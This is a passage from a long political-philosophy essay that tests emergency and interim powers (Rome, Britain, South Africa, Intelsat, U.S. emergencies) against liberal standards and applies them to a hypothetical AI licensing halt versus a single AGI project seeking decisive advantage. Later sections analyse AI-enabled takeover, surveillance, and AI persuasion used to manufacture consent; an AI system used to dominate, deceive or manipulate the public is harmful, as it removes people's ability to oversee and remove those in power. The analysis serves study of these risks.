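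Walzer also denied that an emergency cancels the rights it overrides. In an earlier article on "dirty hands", he imagined a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where bombs are hidden. Walzer thought the politician might be doing what he ought to do and still be guilty of a moral crime, and that we should want him to know that he is guilty.

Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, agrees that rights keep their force, but does not think emergencies need a special morality. She rejects the idea, which she traces mainly to Schmitt, that norms apply only in normal times. If emergencies suspended norms, politicians could do anything without violating them. She points out that governments limit rights for the sake of order every day, for example when they imprison criminals. An emergency is urgent and affects many people, so the balance between order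 and liberty shifts, but leaders must still meet the same moral standards.

This helps the islanders examine the commander's demands one at a time. He may need the army to repel the invasion, but that does not explain why he needs the courts. The balance should also shift back over time. Lazar notes that the longer a threat lasts, the more opportunity a government has to pass well-considered laws about it, which is a reason to put time limits on emergency powers. But time limits can fail. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how Israel's parliament can renew the state of emergency every year, and how renewal has become routine.

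In a later article, *Why Rome Didn't Bark in the Night*, Lazar (2013) separates the legitimacy of an emergency power from the danger of using it. The Romans accepted the dictatorship as legitimate but were still cautious with it. The islanders could likewise accept a single military command as legitimate in wartime but refuse to give it to someone they cannot remove. Lazar does not claim that any emergency power is completely safe, and says that critics must describe a safer one. But her view relies heavily on holding leaders to account. If a commander controlled the courts and the radio, nobody could do much about his abuses, even though the norms would still condemn them.

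The path requirement gives the islanders a reason to keep looking for another plan, even a militarily weaker one. If they split the command between two officers, they might have only a 70 percent chance of driving off the invader, but a 90 percent chance of getting their liberties back if they succeed. Their chance of a free future would then be 63 percent instead of 45. The claim that only one measure will work therefore deserves close scrutiny, especially when the person making it would hold the power.

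### Permission and excuse

Suppose the islanders look carefully, find no other plan, and appoint the commander. They may have acted permissibly, in which case they did nothing wrong, or they may have acted wrongly but with a good excuse, in which case we blame them less or not at all. Walzer's politician fits neither description, because he does what he ought to do and is guilty anyway.

Mill wrote that accepting a temporary dictatorship can be "excused". He may not have meant the word technically, since he also said he was far from condemning it. Readers of Kant disagree about a similar point. On the traditional reading, his permissive laws tolerate acts that remain wrong. *Kant on Permissive Law* argues instead that such acts are genuinely permitted as long as the conditions hold, because reason cannot forbid something and also allow people to do it. On this view, a state does no wrong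 by delaying for a good reason, but delaying without one violates the original prohibition.

A legislature can write a permission into law in advance, with conditions and limits, whereas an excuse comes afterward and depends on what happened. Thomas Jefferson relied on an excuse when he bought the Louisiana Territory from France in 1803, which he believed he lacked the constitutional authority to do. As William Quirk recounts in his introduction to Rossiter, Jefferson thought that officials in such cases must act at their own risk and accept their country's judgment. Voters could still punish him for the purchase, though they could not undo it.

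An excuse of this kind works only if someone is still free to reject it. After the invasion, the commander would control the courts and the radio, so an acquittal, like a referendum held under censorship, would be poor evidence that anyone had freely accepted the excuse.

The islanders probably have a good excuse, and some would say a permission, because they chose the best option they had. The exit is insecure because the commander insists on holding powers that nobody can take back. If he could defend the island just as well while leaving the courts independent, he could remove the danger to the islanders' liberty by giving up that demand, so he cannot use the lack of a safe alternative as an excuse.

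## How often have emergency and interim powers ended as promised?

The 50 percent chance that the islanders' commander would give up power was invented. A real country would have to estimate the chance from what earlier holders of temporary power did. Their record is hard to interpret because emergency powers can continue after the emergency legally ends. Turkey's president declared an emergency in 2016 and let it expire two years later, but by then a new constitution allowed him to keep ruling by decree. In the United States, a national emergency over Iran has been in force since November 1979, and Americans have voted three presidents out of office during that time. Turkey is the clear failure by the standard of exit, which requires that people again hold equal liberty and be able to defend it, even though its emergency ended and the American one has not.

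### Emergencies and democratic decline

States of emergency are common. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) counted at least 137 countries that had one or more between 1985 and 2014. Their later book, *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, reports that at least 125 national governments declared one over COVID-19 alone. Most of the democracies among them remained democracies, so the useful question is how much an emergency raises the risk that a democracy ends.

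Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In an earlier version of the study, described in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they found an increase of 59 percent. They measured erosion using ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which draws on more than 3,000 country experts, and identified 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down. They then compared these cases with two sources of data on declared emergencies, adjusting for factors such as economic development and inequality. The difference between the two versions is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure, but both show a large effect.

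A 75 percent increase can still leave the risk fairly low. If a democracy has a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in a year without an emergency, an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5 percent, and a one-year emergency would usually do no lasting damage. But if the yearly risk stays about the same, a ten-year emergency would raise the chance of erosion over the decade from 18 percent to 30 percent. The length of an emergency would then matter as much as the decision to declare one.

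Lührmann and Rooney also reported that when a significant decline in democracy coincided with a state of emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases. This figure leaves out every emergency during which democracy held steady, so it is not the share of all emergencies that end in collapse. To know whether an emergency made a decline more likely to end in collapse, we would also need the collapse rate for declines without an emergency.

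### Cause or symptom

Emergency powers might tempt a ruler who had no earlier plan to stay in power. But a ruler who is already taking over the state might also declare an emergency because it helps him, which would make the emergency partly a result of the takeover. Or some shock might cause both the emergency and democracy's decline. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, and an economic crisis can weaken a democracy in many other ways. Researchers can adjust for the causes they can measure, but not for a president's private intention to stay in office.

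Turkey fits the second account better than the first. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had tightened its control over the media and the courts before soldiers attempted a coup in 2016. The emergency then let the government move much faster. By early 2019, according to Lührmann and Rooney, it had jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting the coup, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. While these restrictions were in place, the country adopted the constitution that made Erdoğan's new powers permanent. The emergency probably made Turkey's democratic decline, which had already begun, much harder to reverse.

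The institute compared Turkey with Hungary, Venezuela, India and South Korea. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the constitutional rules on emergencies early on, and from 2015 it ruled under one extended emergency after another, citing migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. It often used the powers for matters unrelated to the crisis it cited. The institute chose all five countries because they were stable democracies that later declined, so comparing them helps explain how emergencies can speed up a decline, but not how often they do. The institute notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

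Natural disasters offer a better test because rulers can't create them as a pretext for gaining power. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found that democratic decline was linked to emergencies that followed domestic man-made events, such as unrest, but not to those that followed natural disasters. It also found that courts and opposition parties limit the abuse. These results suggest that emergency powers don't corrupt every government that holds them. But a government fighting a flood has less use for powers over its critics than one facing protests, so the kind of power may matter as much as the ruler's intentions.

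*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorism could weaken a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter more than emergency powers. If so, a government could end its emergency on time and still leave behind the police agencies and habits of suspicion that did most of the harm.

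Many emergencies are also illegal from the start or become so. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their own constitutions more often than democracies did, and emergencies were more likely to be unlawful after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Surprisingly, they were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because a stricter rule is easier to break. A president who needs nobody's approval can lawfully do what another president can do only by violating the constitution, so the 13 percent is a poor measure of how much harm emergencies do.

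Such a rule worked in South Korea. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it. Lawmakers got past the soldiers and voted to end it, and Yoon gave way about six hours after his declaration. The institute credits large crowds, the assembly's staff and some hesitation among the troops. The lawmakers needed the legal right to end martial law, but they could not have used it if the soldiers had kept them out.

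These studies suggest that emergency powers are most dangerous when a government already wants to escape its limits and can use the powers against opponents at home. This finding offers citizens limited reassurance because they have to decide whether to grant the powers before they know what the government wants.

### National emergencies in the United States

The United States has the best-documented record of a power that lapses by default. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared during the bank crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that, under the Act, an emergency ends automatically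 after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress can also end an emergency.

Under the National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency expires after one year unless renewed. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026. By a count of its entries, 47 were clearly in force on that date and 34 had ended. The other ten were all more than a year old and had no recorded ending or renewal, so some or all of them may have lapsed. Of the 47 in force, 24 had lasted more than ten years, and the median age was just over eleven years.

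Presidents ended 32 of the 34 emergencies. Congress ended only the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023, through a resolution that President Biden signed. Only one emergency clearly ended by lapsing. It protected Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, and it expired in June 2013, a year after President Obama declared a new emergency that protected the same property. Another, declared over Iran in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but it has continued since.

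Some emergencies also ended only to be declared again. Since 1983, presidents have issued six separate declarations titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations" because the ordinary law on exports kept expiring before Congress renewed it. That law's sunset clause therefore helped create the sixth emergency, which began in August 2001 and was still in force in June 2026.

President Carter declared the oldest U.S. national emergency still in effect on November 14, 1979, ten days after students seized the American embassy in Tehran. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), President Trump extended it for another year, until November 2027, because, he said, relations "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in January 1981, the month the hostages came home. Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump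 Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* that Trump renewed that emergency in September.

Congress has trouble stopping this because it lost its strongest means of control, a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency this way, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress may not bypass the president like this, and Congress then changed the Act. It now needs either the president's signature or two thirds of each house. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* describes how, in 2019, majorities in both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border but could not override his veto. The American system therefore fails Rossiter's condition that the people who hold a power should not decide when it ends.

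Most of these emergencies are economic sanctions, which makes the record less alarming than the numbers alone would imply. The sanctions freeze the property of foreign officials, arms dealers and drug traffickers, and do little to restrict most Americans' liberty. Ending one can also have drawbacks, because it may release frozen assets or look like a concession. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, says that presidents abused emergency powers surprisingly little before 2019, even though a declaration gives them access to 137 statutory powers. Before then, the few declarations that did not concern sanctions all followed sudden events, such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina.

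But emergency powers kept in place for good reasons can later be misused. The Spokesman-Review (2025) reported that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025. The Brennan Center lists eleven in just over a year after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, including several that he used to impose tariffs. In August 2026 he declared another, over the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). He had also declared a grid emergency in 2020, which the Brennan Center's list does not show as renewed. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, worries that fear of catastrophic AI risks could have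 a similar effect by getting officials used to invoking such powers before any emergency has occurred.

### Four temporary powers

Emergency declarations are only one kind of temporary power. Two older cases of emergency rule and two interim arrangements show a wider range of results.

*Rome.* From about 500 BC, a consul could appoint a dictator at the Senate's request to do a particular job, such as fighting an invader or holding an election. The dictator had to resign when the job was done, or after six months at the latest. According to Livy, Cincinnatus defeated an enemy army in 458 BC and resigned on the sixteenth day. The early stories are partly legend, but Roman tradition records more than seventy dictators over three centuries and hardly any who tried to stay in office. The Romans stopped appointing them after 202 BC. In 82 BC, after capturing Rome with his own army, Sulla revived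 the office without a time limit. He killed many of his opponents, rewrote the constitution and then resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC, and a group of senators murdered him within weeks.

*Britain.* On November 21, 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the government ban organizations, exclude people from Great Britain without a trial, and hold suspects for up to seven days without charge. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian, and the Act was to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament always did, and it passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. For years the Labour opposition voted against renewal and lost. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain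 had kept suspects too long without bringing them before a judge, and the government responded by formally opting out of that obligation. The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the temporary law with a permanent one, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. The permanent Act improved on the old law in some ways, such as dropping the power to exclude people and requiring a judge to approve longer detention.

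South Africa's white minority government and its opponents did not trust each other enough to write a final constitution before the first election open to all races. In 1993 they agreed on an interim one, with 34 principles that the final text had to respect and that nobody could amend. The parliament elected in April 1994 had two years to adopt the final text by a two-thirds majority, and did so in May 1996. In September, the new Constitutional Court refused to certify the text, partly because it did not protect basic rights well enough against later amendment. Parliament revised the text, the court approved it in December, and it took effect in February 1997.

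In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries set up Intelsat, a joint organization to run communications satellites. The American company Comsat initially held about 61 percent of the votes and managed the system. The other members accepted this because only the United States had the necessary technology, but they insisted on calling the arrangement interim and on a timetable for negotiating a permanent one, due to take effect by 1970. The talks ran late, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They gave every member state a vote in an assembly and capped any one member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40 percent. Comsat's role as manager ended in stages over the following years.

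### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could end the power | If nobody acted | Next order settled in advance? | Did the holder depend on others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome before Sulla | The dictator, by resigning | It lapsed, with no renewal | Yes, the ordinary republic | Yes, on the Senate and citizen soldiers | Dictators left on time, as far as we know |
| Britain, 1974 | Parliament | It lapsed | No | Only weakly, since governments usually led the majority | A permanent law after 26 years |
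| South Africa, 1993 | An elected assembly, with a court's approval | It continued, but a deadlock led to a referendum and possibly a new election | In part, through 34 principles | Yes, no party had two thirds of the assembly | Replaced in under three years |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The member states, by agreement | It continued | In part, through a timetable for talks | Yes, on partners' ground stations and traffic | Replaced three years late |

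Whether a power would lapse or continue by default mattered less than we might expect. The British law and the American emergencies lapse unless somebody renews them, and people kept renewing them. The interim arrangements in South Africa and Intelsat would have continued if nobody had acted, yet permanent ones replaced both. An automatic end worked in Rome, where the dictator's term could not simply be renewed. Where renewal is possible, a sunset clause mostly leaves the decision to whoever can renew, and a British government with a majority or an American president could usually count on renewal. Temple University describes this as the "exit problem", in which a legal system has careful rules for starting an emergency and weak ones for ending it.

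Whether those in power depend on others seems to matter more. A satellite call needs a ground station at both ends, so Comsat could not have run a global telephone business by itself. European governments could also threaten to build their own system. In South Africa, the African National Congress won about 63 percent of the vote in 1994, just short of the two thirds it needed to write the constitution alone. But British ministers needed very little from the people the terrorism law affected most, many of whom were Irish and had few allies in Parliament.

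Agreeing in advance on what will follow an interim arrangement also seems to help, although the South African negotiators agreed only on principles and the Intelsat members agreed on little more than a date for the talks. The South African principles gave the losing side a reason to accept an interim government it could not control, and gave the court a standard to apply. British ministers never had to describe the law that would follow the temporary one, and the permanent law kept many of the same powers.

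Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. In the table, the three arrangements that ended more or less as planned are also the three in which the holder depended on others and the next order was at least partly settled, so either feature could explain the results, or neither. The match could also be a coincidence. A feature equally likely to be present or absent in each case would match all four results by chance one time in sixteen. With four features to compare, the chance that at least one would match is about 23 percent, assuming the features are independent.

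These cases also can't show how often temporary powers end on time, because they are famous examples rather than a random sample. Libya adopted an interim constitutional declaration in August 2011 with a timetable measured in months, and still had no permanent constitution fourteen years later. The two modern successes, Intelsat and South Africa's interim constitution, were also easier cases than the kind Rawls had in mind. Intelsat restricted nobody's basic liberties, and South Africa's interim constitution gave most of the population the vote for the first time. Britain's law did take basic liberties away, and it became permanent.

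Even a few cases can refute a general claim. Britain's experience shows that a sunset clause with regular votes in a free parliament does not guarantee that emergency powers will end, and Intelsat shows that a dominant member will sometimes give up control under an agreement it made when it was strongest.

Rome offers the most useful comparison, because the city, the title and the tradition of a six-month limit stayed the same while the dictator's position changed. The early dictators commanded citizens who expected to return to their farms after the campaign. Sulla's and Caesar's soldiers relied on their generals for pay, plunder and land, and followed them against Rome itself. Much else had changed by then, including the size of Rome's empire and the violence of its politics, so the change in the army may not be the whole explanation. But only the people whose cooperation the dictator needed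 had ever been able to enforce the six-month limit, and it stopped working once he no longer needed them.

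## What would a temporary concentration of AI control have to show?

Rome's early dictators left on time partly because they needed soldiers who wanted to go home, but someone who controls the most capable AI systems may need hardly anyone. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that once AI does the economic and military work, people would have no valuable labor to withhold, so strikes and uprisings would have little effect. A dictator's death might not help either, because AI systems could go on enforcing his wishes. If this is even partly right, anyone seeking such control should have to justify the arrangement beforehand, because it would be reckless to let them take control and then wait to see how they behave.

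Neither Rawls nor Simmons discusses AI, but their conditions together imply six demands:

1. Reasonably favorable conditions have really lapsed, so that free institutions cannot deal with the danger.
2. No less restrictive measure would work.
3. The people left with less liberty could accept the arrangement for the sake of their own liberties. They include people in countries that have no part in it.
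4. Everyone keeps liberty of conscience and the integrity of the person.
5. The measure removes the danger that justifies it.
6. Exit is likely.

Demands 1 to 4 specify what Simmons's test of moral permissibility requires of restrictions on liberty. Demands 5 and 6 concern whether the measure is likely to be effective.

### A licensing body and a single project

Suppose the countries with nearly all of the world's largest data centers set up a joint licensing body. For two years, nobody in those countries may train an AI system more capable than the best existing one. The body inspects data centers and fines companies that break the rule, but it builds no AI itself. Companies can appeal to the courts, and the body's power lapses after two years unless the national legislatures renew it.

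Suppose instead that one government merges its country's leading AI companies into a single project that answers to a small committee. The project's systems learn to do AI research, improve themselves quickly, and within a year become far more capable than anyone else's. The project's lead is then large enough to achieve complete world domination. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this a "decisive strategic advantage" in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). The committee promises that it will stop others from building similar systems only until it can safely share its own.

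The licensing body does not have concentrated AI control in the full sense, since courts and legislatures can overrule it. The halt may not restrict a basic liberty, because Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include the right to own and run means of production. The halt is still worth testing, because people who fear the same danger could try it instead of the project.

### Have free institutions stopped working?

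The project has to show that free institutions can no longer work, because nobody could vote out or overrule its committee, and Rawls allowed such a suspension of democracy only under that condition. The licensing body does not have to show this, because the halt leaves elections, courts and newspapers as they were.

The committee's best argument is that if AI systems improve from week to week, a legislature that takes a year to pass a law will always be too late. But the legislature was evidently working when it debated and passed the law creating the project. The need for speed might justify letting officials shut down a dangerous system at once and explain themselves to the legislature within days, but it does not justify ending oversight for years.

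A defender of the project could reply that nobody will be able to stop the AI by the time free institutions have visibly failed. Rawls conceded that waiting for an imminent danger can look irrational, and sometimes suicidal, to anyone who wants to maximize total benefits. This is a good reason to act early, but people who act early have more options, including a halt on training, so they have less need to suspend anyone's political liberties.

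Demand 2 applies here. For political speech, Rawls required that there be "no alternative way" to prevent the loss of liberty. The licensing body must therefore explain why it cannot test each new system and license the safe ones. It might answer that nobody yet knows how to test them reliably, which would be a good answer until reliable tests exist. If they appeared after six months, the remaining eighteen months of the halt would need a new justification.

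The project must explain why the halt would not be enough. Perhaps a powerful country has refused to join it and is training systems in secret. Even then, the committee would have to explain why one government should run the project alone. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, because the other members could oppose one that became more authoritarian. A government that could have formed such a coalition and chose not to would fail demand 2.

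### Who has to be able to accept it?

The halt binds every developer in the member countries, so a representative citizen can judge it for all of them. She could reasonably accept giving up two years of better AI for some protection against a disaster that could end all her liberties. The halt affects some people more than others, since the leading companies keep their lead and poorer countries wait longer for useful systems. But these are mainly losses of income and opportunity.

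The project leaves billions of people with much less liberty than its committee has, and most of them live in other countries. Rawls worked out his two principles for a single society, so another argument is needed to show that foreigners' acceptance matters. The philosopher Bernard Williams can supply one. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he argued that if A coerces B and also claims that B would be wrong to fight back, A owes B a justification. The Spartans openly treated the helots, whom they had enslaved, as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials declared war on them on taking office. The Spartans therefore claimed no authority over the helots, although Williams thought that enslaving them surely violated their rights.

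If the project sabotages a foreign data center and calls its owners criminals when they rebuild it, the committee is claiming authority over them. It therefore cannot dismiss their objections by saying they are foreigners. Williams wrote about states and their subjects, but he counted as a subject anyone in a state's power whom the state thinks it may rightfully coerce. A project with a decisive advantage could have everyone on Earth as its subjects in this sense.

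Forethought recommends offering excluded countries major benefits and credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. Under the priority of liberty, wealth cannot make up for lost liberty, so whether the offer is acceptable depends on the reassurances. The committee will find it hard to make these credible when it could break its word without consequences.

Forethought also argues that including every country may add little. Giving 100 million people a say instead of one increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This makes sense if the aim is for a wide range of values to shape the future. But representing 300 million people elsewhere does not make a woman in an excluded country any safer, and demand 3 is met only if she could accept the project.

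A better argument for excluding some governments is that they might make the project more authoritarian. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system. In the countries most likely to join a shared project, only 31 percent did. Demand 3 can allow this exclusion, because it does not require every government to have a vote. But people in excluded countries would still need protection they could enforce, such as a court that could stop the project from acting against them.

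### Conscience and the person

The licensing body can do its job by inspecting buildings and machines. If it also banned papers on training methods or read researchers' private messages, it would restrict freedom of thought and fail demand 4. It also may not silence its critics. Rawls imagined a democratic people in a military rivalry with an autocratic power. They decide to renounce nuclear weapons and start disarming alone, hoping the other side will follow. He granted that this could be highly dangerous, but thought the danger had no bearing on whether they could discuss it freely. By the same reasoning, citizens may argue that the halt should end tomorrow, or that their country should stop developing AI while its rivals continue.

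The project faces stronger temptations. To prevent a rival from emerging, it might watch everyone with enough computing power to train one. It would also have systems that could deceive or wear down its opponents. The committee might never use them that way, but nobody outside could check. People would then keep their liberty of conscience only as long as the committee chose to respect it, and a promise to do so would not satisfy demand 4.

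### Does the danger go away?

A two-year halt only postpones the danger unless someone uses the time well. If companies keep buying chips and double their computing power each year, they will have four times as much when the halt ends. If nobody has learned by then how to make more capable systems safe, the halt may have made things worse. To meet demand 5, the licensing body has to plan work for the two years, such as safety research on existing systems and training for inspectors, and show that the work is getting done.

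A project without rivals might do better here, because it could slow down whenever its systems looked unsafe. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favors at least a short-term monopoly for this reason. It suggests that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. But it also argues that no single country should end up in control of superintelligence, because of the risk of world dictatorship.

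The project's success depends partly on which danger its committee cites. A monopoly may reduce the danger that hurried developers will lose control of their systems, but the project has itself created the danger that somebody will dominate everybody else. Forethought also warns that countries that expect to live under someone else's world government may respond to the project's attempt to get so far ahead by stealing its models, taking shortcuts on safety or launching military strikes.

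The knowledge of how to build advanced AI will not disappear either. If the committee says it must keep control for as long as anyone else could build a dangerous system, it is describing a permanent arrangement. It could avoid this by developing defenses that other countries can operate themselves, which might end the need for its control.

The halt is much more likely to end than the project's control. Legislatures would pay the licensing body's staff, judges could overrule its decisions, and the companies would still have their engineers and chips. Britain's temporary terrorism law shows that legislatures may keep renewing such a power, so a two-year halt could last ten. But citizens would keep the votes and newspapers they need to end it. The project might return power, for example by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders, but as Forethought says, "that would be the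 project's choice". The rest of the world would be unable to remove it from power, just as the islanders were unable to remove their commander.

The halt is most likely to fail by leaving the danger in place. The project might fail even if it removed the danger, because the people it overpowered could neither accept the project nor end it.

### What the probabilities can show

Suppose the committee's advisers see an 80 percent chance that it will avert the danger, an 80 percent chance that it will be willing to give up control afterward, and an 80 percent chance that the public could force it to. If these outcomes are independent, the chance of all three is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

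Someone might object that the world needs only a willing committee or a powerful public, not both. The possible outcomes are as follows:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Danger averted, committee willing to leave, public able to compel it | 51.2% |
| Danger averted, committee willing, public unable | 12.8% |
| Danger averted, committee unwilling, public able | 12.8% |
| Danger averted, committee unwilling, public unable | 3.2% |
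| Danger not averted | 20% |

If the committee leaves willingly but nobody could have made it leave, the exit is incomplete, because people have their liberty back but may not be able to defend it. If the committee is unwilling and the public has to force it out, people may regain their liberty only after fighting a committee that owns the world's most powerful weapons. Counting both outcomes as successes raises the total to about 77 percent. The lower figure is the chance of a secure exit without a fight.

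The three chances are also unlikely to be independent. A committee that knows the public could remove it may be more willing to step down, which would improve the odds. But systems powerful enough to avert the danger may also be powerful enough to resist the public. If averting the danger reduced the public's chance of compelling the committee to 30 percent, the whole path would have only a 19 percent chance of success.

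A calculation like this helps with the test of effectiveness because it shows that several fairly safe steps can together make a risky path, and it lets us compare that path with others. A 51 percent chance of success is good if the best alternative has a 20 percent chance, but poor if it has a 60 percent chance.

The calculation cannot settle whether the project is permissible, because it leaves out what the committee does to people along the way and whether they could accept it. Rawls criticized a similar calculation in American law. When the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders in 1951, it adopted Judge Learned Hand's formula, which told courts to ask whether the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid it. Rawls objected that even a remote danger could justify a restriction under this test if it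 was great and probable enough, and that the formula read like a maxim of decision theory.

Applied to AI, Hand's formula would permit nearly any restriction of liberty. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh the lost liberty for as long as that risk remained. A government could then suspend elections indefinitely just because it could not rule out a catastrophe. The six demands prevent this because they depend on what the danger makes necessary and what the people affected could accept, as well as on the size of the danger.

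### Manufactured consent

Whether the public would force the committee to leave also depends on whether people still want it gone. If the committee can change their minds, it does not have to resist them, because it could win a referendum and claim to have been right all along.

AI is already good at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. The AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

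The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a human's, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. But the claims did not have to be true. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported experiments with almost 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If an AI has persuaded the public to accept the committee, the public may therefore have accepted it for false reasons.

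These experiments do not show that AI can make a population accept anything. The participants had volunteered, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few campaigns could get most voters to talk for that long. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A referendum held a year after a persuasion campaign stopped would therefore be better evidence than one held the following week.

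But the committee would choose the date, and its campaign might never stop. Many people already ask AI systems for advice, and whoever runs those systems can influence their users repeatedly. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, two AI companies want to merge, and citizens ask their AI advisers about the plan. The same two companies made the advisers, which argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers of persuasive AI could choose which positions it argues for, and so gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it.

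Williams held that acceptance of a power does not justify it if the same coercive power produced the acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains that such a justification would be circular, because the rulers would be using their power to justify that very power. Williams's principle goes a little further than Rawls's warning about people who consent only after being converted against their will, because it also covers people who never noticed they were being converted.

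As Williams admitted, it is hard to decide when power has "produced" someone's acceptance. The committee might persuade people with true statements and good arguments, as governments sometimes do. Aytac also thinks the principle rules out too much. People may accept a state because its power over outsiders has become part of their identity, even though the state has not coerced or dominated them. For example, citizens of the project's home country might support the project because they are proud that their country leads the world.

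This objection matters less for demand 3, which concerns the people who have lost the most liberty. The proud citizens' approval cannot settle the matter if people in excluded countries do not approve. When good arguments persuade the public, its acceptance is real evidence if critics were able to answer those arguments with equally capable AI. If only the committee had such systems, we cannot tell whether people accepted the project on its merits or because they heard a much stronger case for one side.

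Manufactured consent may also be hard to recognize. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a ruler who needs majority support for each policy and can pay to shift public opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones, and the ruler does not know which policy it will prefer next year. Whenever the ruler shifts opinion, it moves the public toward an even split, because a small push can then produce a majority for either side. A country with close votes and fierce arguments may therefore look free even though its ruler can decide every vote.

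A higher threshold would make consent more expensive to manufacture. Suppose 40 percent of people support the committee, and the cost of raising support rises with the square of the percentage points gained. Reaching 50 percent would cost 10², or 100 units, while reaching two thirds would cost about 711, or seven times as much. But if AI makes persuasion cheap enough, the committee could afford to reach two thirds too.

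Kunievsky also considers two opposed elites who take turns in power. Each has some reason to push opinion far enough to one side that the other cannot easily reverse it. If this is right, even a committee that intends to leave may try to lock in the public's views first. It would keep its promise to give up power, but people voting afterward might choose what it had taught them to choose. The best evidence of acceptance would therefore come from before the committee had its most persuasive systems, or from people who could get advice it did not control.

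### The argument from the race

So far, the project has looked much worse than a world without it. Its defenders will say this comparison is unfair, because people would not be free without the project either. Several companies and countries would race to build the same technology, and the race could end in catastrophe or someone's permanent rule.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a race could produce a single winner. She notes that the top AI companies are now within a few months of each other. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that same lead could become an enormous difference in capability. The winner might be whichever company took the fewest precautions, and it would not have promised to give up control later.

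A monopoly, by contrast, could proceed carefully. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says that a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. 80,000 Hours adds that great powers could not fight each other if one country held all the power, and that fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. On this view, a government that refuses to concentrate control fails to protect equal liberty, because it leaves someone else to end it.

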